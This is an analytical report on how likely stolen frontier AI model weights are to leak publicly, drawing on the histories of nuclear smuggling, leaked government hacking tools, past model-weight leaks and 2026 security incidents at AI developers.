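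Counting seizures can also exaggerate the number of thefts. Police found highly enriched uranium in identical packaging in Bulgaria in 1999, in Paris in 2001 and in Moldova in 2011. American and French scientists concluded that it all came from one stockpile, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), and each time the people holding it claimed to have more for sale. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* links two Czech seizures in 1995 to 1994 finds in Prague and the German town of Landshut. If both links are right, seven of the 21 seizures came from two sources, and all 21 came from at most 16 sources.

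Stanev and Fetter use these matches to estimate how many parcels of bomb material existed, borrowing a method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. Biologists mark some animals, release them and see how many they catch again. If they catch the same ones repeatedly, the population is probably small. Stanev and Fetter treat two seizures from one source as a recapture, and estimate that there were about 105 parcels in total, including the 21 seized. The standard deviation is about 70, so the estimate is very rough.

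The same two errors could affect any future record of stolen weights. Private copies would go uncounted, and a single leak might be counted as ten if the model turned up on ten websites. Telling one leak from several would be harder than with uranium, whose composition can identify its source, because copies of a file are identical unless somebody has marked them.

### How extra guards can reduce security

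People with legitimate access have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026). But only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with bomb material or nuclear facilities require staff at those facilities to report suspicious behaviour. In 2014, sabotage at the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium shut down a reactor and caused about €30 million in damage. A seven-year investigation confirmed that an insider was responsible but did not find enough evidence to charge anyone.

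Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Each added guard is another insider who might steal material or help a thief. Guards may also become less vigilant because they expect colleagues to catch what they miss, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

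An invented example shows how the danger from insiders can outweigh the benefit of extra guards. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that outsiders try to rob a site, and that each guard has a 50% chance of stopping them but also a 1% chance of stealing the material.

| Guards | Annual risk from outsiders | Annual risk from guards | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
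| 3 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Three guards are best in this example, and ten are worse than one. The table assumes that guards act independently and always stay alert. Including Sagan's point about vigilance would make large numbers of guards look even worse.

A holder of weights faces the same problem if the people who protect the file can also copy it. Hiring another system administrator to watch the first two adds a third person who could steal the model. The holder can avoid this with protections that give nobody new access, such as a limit on how much data can leave the building or a rule that two people must approve every copy. If ten administrators each have a 1% chance of turning disloyal in a year, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, but the chance that at least two do is 0.4%. The second figure is probably too low,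 since a disloyal employee may recruit a colleague or steal a colleague's password.

An analyst who sees guards, vetting and monitoring at a laboratory therefore needs to know who controls each of them before concluding that a release there is unlikely.

### Helping another holder protect what it has

Governments have reduced the number of countries with bomb material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to prevent nuclear attacks, counts the countries that have at least 1 kg. NTI's *NTI Launches Nuclear Materials Security Index* put the number at 32 in 2012. By 2014 it had fallen to 25, because Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam had eliminated or greatly reduced their stocks (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security*, 2014). NTI's *2020 NTI Index Report* (2020) ranked 22,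 and its *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment* gives the same number for the 2026 edition.

The number of countries with bomb material fell by about a third, from 32 to 22, but the risk did not necessarily fall by as much. On Bunn's reasoning, the number of countries that gave up their material matters less than whether they had the weakest security. Security can also worsen in the countries that still have material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026) finds a dramatic deterioration in Russia and the United States, which together have 79% of the world's bomb material. Both have suspended international cooperation. Russia is producing more material, and the US nuclear regulator has lost some of its independence. Stocks are also growing in several other countries.

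After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for fences, detectors and better accounting of nuclear material at sites in Russia and other former Soviet republics, under programmes that grew out of a 1991 law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. In 1994 it bought about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. The rationale, under Bunn's model, is that thieves are likely to choose the weakest sites, so Americans could gain more from better locks in Russia than from further improvements at home.

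A decade into the joint work, American officials roughly estimated that only 25% to 40% of Russian storage sites had effective protection, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group. The cooperation also depended on good relations. A US–Russian initiative against nuclear terrorism, founded in 2006, grew to 89 member countries but paused after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its successor does not include Russia, China or India.

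An AI developer whose model had been stolen would find it much harder to help the thief secure it. Russia openly owned its uranium and had reason to accept money for guarding it, whereas a thief would probably deny having the weights. Offering help might also look like accepting the theft. Advice about protecting the model could reveal how the developer protects its own copy, and better security at the thief's laboratory would make it harder for the developer's government to monitor or destroy the stolen copy.

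The results would also be hard to check. American inspectors could look at a fence and weigh the uranium that left Kazakhstan, but if a state agreed to delete a stolen model or keep it in one data centre, nobody outside that state could be sure that no other copy existed. Buying the file back would be pointless because the seller could keep a copy.

More limited help might still be possible. A developer could publish general advice on storing weights, or report flaws in widely used server software so that every holder could fix them. Its government could privately warn another government that criminals had broken into one of the latter's contractors. Two governments that held each other's models might agree not to publish them, since each would have something to lose. None of these measures would require the thief to admit the theft publicly, but all would depend on the thief's willingness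 to act.

### The A. Q. Khan network

The main difference between uranium and model weights is that uranium can be in only one place at a time. Its owner can count it and has less after a theft, a smuggler who sells it no longer has it, and a bomb uses it up. Model weights can pass to any number of people without anyone losing their copy, so there is no fixed stock from which to subtract what the police have seized. Nuclear designs can also be copied, and the best-known theft of them began in the Netherlands.

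Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium, enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin it at high speed to separate heavier atoms from lighter ones. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He gained access to centrifuge designs there, partly by translating technical documents. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with the designs and information about the companies that made the parts. Urenco still had all its drawings, so the designs now had two holders.

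Khan's designs became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the 1980s, Khan and a network of foreign businessmen also sold the technology to other countries. Iran received centrifuge drawings and parts from 1987, North Korea obtained centrifuges, and Libya ordered equipment for an entire enrichment plant. The network offered to help Iraq in 1990, but Iraq did not accept. How much Pakistan's leaders knew remains in dispute. Khan took sole responsibility in a televised confession in February 2004, and the president pardoned him.

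The network also sold weapon designs. Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to it. The papers Libya handed over included drawings of a 1960s Chinese warhead. China had apparently given the design to Pakistan about 20 years earlier. The design then passed from Pakistan to the smuggling network and from the network to Libya, and China presumably had no say in either transfer.

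Investigators also found electronic weapon designs on computers belonging to Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco, who had supplied the network with equipment. One design was for a warhead that was smaller and more advanced than Libya's. In 2007 the Swiss government ordered the files destroyed, saying they might reach terrorists or another state. Officials later found copies of some of the documents in the prosecutors' archives. Nobody outside the network knows for certain how many other copies its members made.

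As far as the public record shows, however, nobody has published a complete set of these weapon designs or of Khan's centrifuge drawings. In the about 50 years since Khan left the Netherlands, several governments and smugglers have had the centrifuge designs, and at least some of the smugglers had the weapon designs in a form they could have emailed.

This is evidence against the idea that wide holding leads quickly to public release, but it sets only a loose limit on the risk. For example, if five holders each kept the designs private for 20 years, those 100 holder-years would still be compatible with a release rate of 3% per holder per year, by the test that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratories. At that rate, five holders would have a 78% chance of a release within ten years.

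The holders of the designs also had strong reasons not to publish them. The smugglers made their living by selling them, and their customers were states that wanted secret weapons programmes. Few members of the public could use a warhead design, since they would have no uranium. A stolen AI model would attract many more people, and some of them have the hardware to run it. But a warhead design fits on a laptop and is much easier to smuggle out than a frontier model.

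The case more strongly supports the premise that the number of holders grows after a theft. It also shows that a secret can do great damage without becoming public, since Iran and North Korea obtained centrifuge technology through private deals.

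## What the record of stolen cyber tools shows

Hacking tools are a closer match for stolen weights than centrifuge drawings, because spies, contractors and criminals all want them and most who get them can use them straight away. The most valuable tools are *exploits*, programs that use a flaw in other software to get into a computer or phone. An exploit is a *zero-day* if the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw and so has had no time to fix it.

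Outsiders can steal a stored exploit by hacking its owner or with an insider's help. They can also capture it in use, because an attacker has to send it to the target's machine, and the victim or an eavesdropper may record it. Running a model does not send its weights to anyone, so thefts of stored files are the better guide to what might happen to weights.

### From the NSA to WannaCry

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers posted samples of hacking tools online and offered the rest to the highest bidder. The tools came from a group that security companies call the Equation Group and believe to be a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a report by the security company Check Point, gives the dates of the later events. On 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a list of their files. Microsoft cancelled its February security updates, and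 on 14 March it fixed a first batch of the flaws that the tools exploited. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers released a large cache of the tools themselves, including EternalBlue, which breaks into Windows computers over a network.

The January list had probably alerted the NSA, and through it Microsoft, but many computer owners still hadn't installed the March update when the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world on 12 May. NotPetya, a more destructive program, used it again on 27 June. Both attacks came within eleven weeks of the American tool's release, and neither attacker had needed to steal it. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports that both attacks caused billions of dollars in damage, although Itkin and Cohen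 put WannaCry's cost at hundreds of millions.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the files. The release included FuzzBunch, the program NSA operators used to manage the other tools. They would have had no reason to send it to a target, so the files probably came from somewhere the NSA kept them, such as an office network or a server it used to launch attacks. Some of the files date from mid-2013, so the thief may have had them for up to three years before telling anyone.

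### Two groups that had the tools first

At least two other groups had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers released them. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the China-linked espionage group of that name used a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor, against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar.

Buckeye may never have had the NSA's own files. Based on the technical evidence, Symantec favours the explanation that Buckeye rebuilt the tools from network traffic, possibly after watching an Equation Group attack. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, and it used its own zero-day for one step of its attacks. Even so, its copy worked on newer versions of Windows than the published one. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News he was surprised that Buckeye had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing.

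Buckeye apparently stopped work in mid-2017, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members that November, but someone kept using its exploit and its version of DoublePulsar until at least September 2018. Symantec does not know whether Buckeye had continued operating or had given the tools to an associated group.

The other group, APT31, is also linked to China. Itkin and Cohen found that its exploit Jian was a copy of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit that gives an intruder greater control of a Windows computer and dates from 2013 or earlier. APT31 had made its copy by October 2014, two and a half years before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe. The American defence company Lockheed Martin detected Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw it exploited in March 2017.

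Two teams sometimes find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen had to show that one had copied the other. Both exploits contained the same arbitrary details, such as a window named "h" and a meaningless pair of East Asian characters. Jian also had instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA's programmers had a reason to write those instructions, because EpMe shared code with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had apparently kept them without knowing what they were for.

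APT31 must have had the actual files, but it didn't necessarily break into the NSA to get them. Itkin and Cohen suggest that it could have captured them during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, found them on a third party's network that APT31 was also monitoring, or taken them by attacking the NSA's infrastructure. In the first two cases, APT31 would have caught the files while the NSA was using them. Only the third is close to what a thief of weights would have to do.

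There is no sign that either group published what it took. Both cases therefore fit Banerjee's expectation that states will seldom publish a stolen model. They fit the other half of the argument less well, because the NSA is among the best-resourced agencies in the world, yet at least three outside groups ended up with its tools.

### Losses at the CIA, Hacking Team and Trenchant

In April 2016 Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the CIA's hacking unit, copied its backup files. He gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The CIA did not notice the theft until then. A court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. The CIA's internal reviewers could only estimate that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They found that staff shared administrator passwords, that the unit had no effective controls on removable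 drives, and that it had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another. They admitted that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of publishing it, the CIA might still not know.

WikiLeaks' Vault 7 release made the theft public at once but included only part of the arsenal. WikiLeaks published mostly manuals and internal pages, with source code for only a few tools, and said it was holding back working cyberweapons.

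In July 2015 a hacker calling himself Phineas Fisher posted almost all the files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files came to about 400 gigabytes and included source code, which the i-Soon leak did not. Within days criminals were using one of the company's exploits, which targeted the Flash browser add-on. Five years later, spyware built partly from the leaked code was still turning up on diplomats' computers.

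Peter Williams, a general manager at Trenchant, stole for money and had every reason to keep his thefts quiet. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the US government and selected allies. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* states that he took eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker under written contracts that paid extra if he provided support. Details from his plea hearing, reported by CyberScoop, identify the broker as Operation Zero. MeriTalk reports that the US Treasury found Operation Zero then sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

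Williams admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million. A prosecutor put his price at up to $4 million, about a ninth of that loss. A disloyal employee may accept far less for a secret than it is worth to its owner. Williams could also choose what to sell. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that he had access to all of Trenchant's products, and that his lawyer maintained he sold only those he thought least likely to do harm. Someone selling a model's weights cannot hold back the dangerous parts.

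### iPhone exploits that reached criminals

Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, had at least three successive users in 2025. In February, Google researchers caught a surveillance company's customer using parts of it (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Coruna*, 2026). That summer UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group, hid the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected iPhones in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a very large set of fake websites, mostly about finance, where it stole cryptocurrency from visitors anywhere in the world.

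The criminals were also careless with the Coruna kit. They put a debugging version online that exposed the exploits and their internal code names, and Google's researchers collected the whole set. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, later did the same through links in Google's report that still worked. A capable stranger could presumably have done it too. Coruna was therefore close to public, even though nobody had announced a release.

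Coruna's origin is uncertain but may be American. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees attribute at least part of it to Trenchant. Williams's sales might explain how it got out, but the announcement of his sentence does not name the tools he sold. Google's researchers say the route is unclear and suspect an active market in second-hand zero-days.

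A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, became fully public. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, published on 18 March 2026, the kit's users between November 2025 and January 2026 included customers of the Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense, an unidentified group that targeted people in Saudi Arabia, and UNC6353 again. On 24 March, *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Kit Newer Version Leaks on GitHub* (Apostol, 2026) reported that anyone could download a version of the kit.

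The Hacker News (2026) traces the GitHub copy to hacked websites used by UNC6353 and reports that another group, TA446, was using the same version. PARS Defense had encrypted its exploits on their way to the victim's phone and scrambled parts of the code to make them hard to read, but UNC6353's spyware still contained the programmers' comments and debugging messages. The public copy therefore came from one of the less careful users. This fits the weakest-link argument, but a single case cannot show how often leaks happen this way.

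Publicity may have contributed to both outcomes. Kaspersky got Coruna through links that Google had published, and DarkSword reached GitHub within a week of Google's report on it. News of a stolen model, by contrast, would not lead strangers to a web page where they could download the weights.

### Why the record does not give a release rate

The table lists the cases roughly in the order in which the copies left their owners or first came into view.

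| Tools and original holder | Later holders | How the copies moved | Time between steps | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpMe, NSA | APT31 | Captured files, route unknown | About a year or more from the NSA's version to APT31's | Not through APT31 |
| Spyware and exploits, Hacking Team | Phineas Fisher | Hacker stole stored files | Posted July 2015 | Yes |
| DoublePulsar variant, NSA | Buckeye, perhaps another group | Probably rebuilt from recorded traffic | At least two and a half years in use | Not through Buckeye |
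| EternalBlue and others, NSA | Shadow Brokers | Probably theft of stored files | Eight months from first samples to main release | Yes |
| Vault 7 tools, CIA | WikiLeaks | Insider took stored files | Under a year from theft to first publication | Partly |
| Eight components, Trenchant | Operation Zero and at least one customer | Insider sold stored files | Thefts over three years | No sign of it |
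| Coruna, maker unconfirmed | Surveillance customer, UNC6353, criminals | Unclear, possibly resale | Three users within a year | Nearly |
| DarkSword, maker unknown | At least three sets of users | Unclear, then copied from hacked websites | Under five months from first known use to release | Yes |

The release rate is the number of releases divided by the number of holder-years. The table lists four releases, if Vault 7 counts as one. Nobody knows the number of holder-years, because an organisation that has kept its exploits secret does not announce that it has any. So the next table uses three invented totals for the twelve years from 2015 to 2026. The last column applies each rate to five independent holders.

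| Organisations holding such tools (invented) | Holder-years | Release rate per holder-year | Chance of a release by five holders in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 | 1.7% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 1,200 | 0.33% | 15.4% |
| 500 | 6,000 | 0.07% | 3.3% |

The same four events could therefore mean that a release is more likely than not or that it is improbable. A total of 20 is probably too low if contractors and their customers count, though perhaps few of i-Soon's 43 bureaus held exploits of their own. It is also unclear whether a police unit with one purchased exploit should count as much as the NSA.

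Four releases would be a weak basis for estimating the rate even if the total were known. If releases happen at a steady rate, a count of four is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number from about 1.1 to 10.2, so the small count alone leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of about nine.

Three of the four releases also began when the tools' original owner, who corresponds to the AI developer, lost control of them. The risk of release after a theft of weights depends on how thieves and their recipients behave, and the sample of that behavior is even smaller. The Shadow Brokers published their tools, Operation Zero resold its tools, Buckeye and APT31 used theirs for spying, and UNC6353 exposed its copy on a website.

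Escaped tools became public in four of the eight known cases, but the true share is almost certainly lower because publication is one of the main ways thefts are discovered. Everybody knew about the Shadow Brokers as soon as they posted, whereas Symantec reported Buckeye's copying three years after it began, and Itkin and Cohen reported Jian more than six years after APT31 made it. The CIA reviewers' admission is further evidence of this bias. If all the undiscovered escapes stayed private, the share would be 10% if there have been 40 escapes in total and 1% if there have been 400.

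The record therefore cannot provide a number for the series formula. It does show that the release rate for well-funded agencies is above zero and that copies can reach several new holders within a year.

### How long exploits last

Many exploits stay secret for years. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile. They estimated that an exploit and the flaw it uses last 6.9 years on average between the first private discovery and public disclosure. A quarter last less than 1.5 years, and a quarter last more than 9.5 years. These figures are close to the 2.0 and 9.6 years that a constant rate of disclosure with the same average would give, so the chance of disclosure is fairly steady, at about 13.5% each year.

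The 13.5% figure is not a release probability, because an exploit's life can end without the exploit file ever leaving its owner's server. The software's maker may find the flaw, or an outside researcher may report it. Ablon and Bogart estimate that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile within a year.

In such a rediscovery, two teams examine the same program and notice the same mistake. Neither copies from the other, so it is not a leak. How often this happens depends on how many people are looking and how well hidden the flaw is, not on how well the first team guards its files. Counting rediscoveries as leaks would make an agency with 100 exploits and perfect security appear to lose between five and six a year.

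Nobody will reproduce another developer's weights by chance. The closest equivalent to rediscovery is another company training an equally capable model, which makes a stolen copy less valuable but doesn't make it public. This also tends to happen sooner than rediscovery does. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, a stolen model loses its advantage much faster than a typical exploit.

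### Differences between exploits and weights

Exploits are so small that Itkin and Cohen compare moving a stolen cyber weapon between continents to sending an email. One module of the spyware that came with Coruna is 257 kilobytes, and a terabyte would hold nearly four million files of that size. Limiting how much data can leave a network would not protect an exploit, but it can make model weights harder to steal, whether from the developer or from a thief who already has them. This lowers the risk for weights. The limit is not reliable on its own, however, because an insider can carry data out on a removable drive, and the CIA's upper estimate of what was stolen from it is 34 terabytes.

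Attackers expose an exploit when they use it, but running a model does not ordinarily expose its weights. This further lowers the risk for weights, because it rules out the route by which Buckeye probably got its tools and DarkSword reached the public. The risk would fall less if an army installed a model on field equipment that an enemy might capture. The larger danger remains, because three of the four public releases in the table came, or probably came, from stored files rather than from use.

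But use is also how outsiders discover that an exploit has been stolen. Lockheed Martin caught Jian in an attack, and Google's researchers followed Coruna from user to user because each had to send it to victims. A state that ran a stolen model only in its own data centre would not expose it this way. The developer might not learn that the weights had been stolen, and its government could not then press the thief to secure them or stop sharing them. Copies could therefore spread further before anyone tried to intervene, which raises the risk of public release.

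Software makers can patch the flaw that an exploit uses, which limits the damage but does not end it. Coruna does not work on the latest version of Apple's iPhone software, and Apple had fixed all six flaws behind DarkSword by the time of Google's report. Adam Boynton of Jamf, which manages Apple devices, told CyberScoop that the episode was evidence that Apple's security was working. But CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reports that up to a quarter of iPhones were still running the older system. Apple sent warnings to the lock screens of phones with out-of-date software. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released its patch.

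Nobody can patch leaked weights. This does not by itself make a release more likely, but it makes the harm last longer.

Patches also affect how carefully people guard an exploit. In January 2024 Apple fixed the flaw that Coruna used against the newest phones it could attack, 13 months before Google's researchers first saw the kit in use. By then the kit's owner may have cared little who else had it, and a broker could sell it cheaply to people who would never have got a new zero-day. The risk may be lower for a new frontier model than cases like this suggest, because its holders would value it more. These cases are a better guide to what happens to a stolen model once its holders have something newer.

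While an exploit still works, though, its holders have a reason not to share it. Each additional user makes discovery more likely, and discovery can lead to a patch that makes the exploit worthless to all of them. A state that gives stolen weights to a contractor does not take this risk, because the developer cannot disable them. States may therefore share weights more freely than their best exploits, at least with organisations that have the computing power to run them.

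## What past leaks of model weights show

Model weights have also leaked, though no known leak involved a copy that a state had stolen. In the three best-known cases, from 2022 to 2024, strangers could soon download the model. One leak came from the developer's own copy, and the other two came from people who had received the weights with the developer's permission.

### Three models that became public

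In October 2022 intruders broke into NovelAI, an online service that generates stories and pictures, and its image model spread online. Anlatan, the company that owns NovelAI, sent GitHub a takedown notice about a user's pages that linked directly to its leaked software. It had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. In November it complained to Google about a notebook on Colab, Google's service for running code, that people were using to distribute the leaked weights. Google's form did not accept a Colab address, according to a copy of the complaint in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*.

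The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that no theft of model weights had been confirmed. This is probably true only of frontier models, because the NovelAI breach looks like such a theft.

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents. In a torrent, downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so no single server holds the only copy. Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the link. The source was apparently one of the approved recipients, but nobody has publicly established which.

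In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on 4chan. The technology news site VentureBeat reported speculation that the French company Mistral was covertly leaking its own work, since it often released models without fanfare. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built that model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was still useful to strangers, matching or beating Mistral's strongest open-weight model in most early tests, according to The Decoder, a German AI news site.

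Two of the three leaks came from new holders, which supports the premise that each one adds some risk. But these recipients had much less reason to keep the weights secret than a thief would. Meta was already sharing LLaMA with outsiders, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly".

The LLaMA leak also gives only a rough estimate of the release rate. To use two invented numbers of holders, if 100 people had the weights for a week, that is 1.9 holder-years, and one release in that time is a rate of 0.52 per holder per year. If 1,000 people had them for a week, the rate was 0.052. Either rate is probably too high for other models because, as with stolen exploits, cases without a leak go uncounted.

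### Narrower escapes in 2026

No similar release of a leading closed model appears to have come to light in 2025 or 2026. Some incidents came close, and others exposed something other than weights.

Intruders accessed incomplete model weights at Fireworks AI in October 2026. Fireworks runs models for other companies, so it also held its customers' weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers and that its investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The group also stole "secrets", the credentials that give people and programs access to other systems. A break-in at a hosting company can therefore expose several developers' models at once, and the stolen credentials may help the thieves break into another organisation.

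In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error (OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026)). The company had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. One programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other languages, and that version stayed available. The leak did not include model weights. This mistake is less likely with weights because a frontier model is too big to be included in a software package unnoticed.

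In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company unveiled it. They guessed its web address from the format of earlier ones and used a contractor's credentials, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Slop. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. The intruders could only query Mythos, so they did not obtain its weights.

In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If the accusation is true, the laboratories may have queried Claude because model weights are hard to steal, but querying is also cheaper than a break-in and probably less likely to lead to prison.

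### RAND's attackers and security levels

A RAND study offers a scale for comparing how well organisations guard their model weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates how feasible each is for different attackers, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand the corresponding category and any weaker ones. The last column of the table applies the categories to a holder of stolen weights.

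| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A stranger tries common passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | A criminal scans the internet for badly configured servers and finds the holder's |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A gang spends months on the holder, or an employee copies the file |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | A foreign service has the holder on a long list of targets |
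| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | The same service makes this copy one of its main goals |

Even SL5 does not guarantee protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed requirements for AI data centres, describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

The LLaMA and miqu leaks required no hacking skill, because the people responsible apparently already had access. RAND's scale still counts such people as insider threats, so a holder would need security level 3 (SL3) to have a good chance of stopping them. Many contractors probably fall short of that, even with a decent firewall.

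The levels measure how hard it is to take the weights from a holder that wants to keep them, not how likely the holder is to publish them.

### Where the leading developers stand

Outsiders can only estimate how well developers protect their weights. *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that the companies' security levels are not publicly stated. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines and laptops, though developers will probably confine the weights increasingly to data centres.

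Developers are probably still below security level 5 (SL5). The *SL5 Standard*, last updated in June 2026, sets a target of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. Its 43 controls mostly cover buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to plan. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, also calls for a national effort to reach SL5. These sources don't show whether a particular developer is nearer SL2 or SL4.

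Two events in October 2026 added some evidence. The first was an intrusion at Anthropic by Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) recounts that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

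Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral's AI agents had seen only limited information from its sales, personnel and IT systems, and that model weights, source code and users' conversations were safe (Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026)). It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside product (Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026)).

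The business software Anthropic uses was evidently easier to enter than the software it made itself. This is poor evidence about the machines that store the weights, because they may be much better protected. Still, a thief could learn a lot from staff messages, such as who administers those machines and when the administrators are away. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the intrusion, while Cathedral may gain from playing it up because it sells security.

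An OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI had found a recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Security footage showed the engineer near the conference room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use the room, according to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

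The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private talks, and his trial is set for 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*). In November a judge granted him bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer was wrong to presume the investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*).

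A hidden microphone could record ideas about how to build a model, but not terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a person can convey some of these ideas in a brief conversation. If the charge is true, someone inside a leading developer was willing to take a serious personal risk to collect its secrets, but the case doesn't show that such a person could have copied the model.

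### What a theft reveals about the thief

A state that steals weights from a developer at SL3 has probably shown that it can attack at the fourth level or above, but its own security could still be SL2. A defender has to close every way in because an attacker needs only one, and an agency may employ different people for the two jobs. The NSA and the CIA were both skilled attackers when they lost their hacking tools.

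In June 2026, The Next Web (2026) quoted an account of a disputed test in which Mythos got through American classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". The account may be exaggerated, and this was a test by the American side rather than an enemy breach. But if the account is even roughly right, a determined attacker could have quickly got through the classified networks of a government with some of the world's best hackers.

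A state also has some advantages in guarding stolen weights. Intelligence services already have vetted staff, guarded buildings and *isolated networks*, which have no connection to the internet. On such a network, nobody can accidentally put the model on a public server, and a distant criminal can't log in. A commercial developer can't cut itself off so completely, because millions of customers send it questions. The weights might therefore be harder to steal from a state laboratory with a few hundred users than from the original developer.

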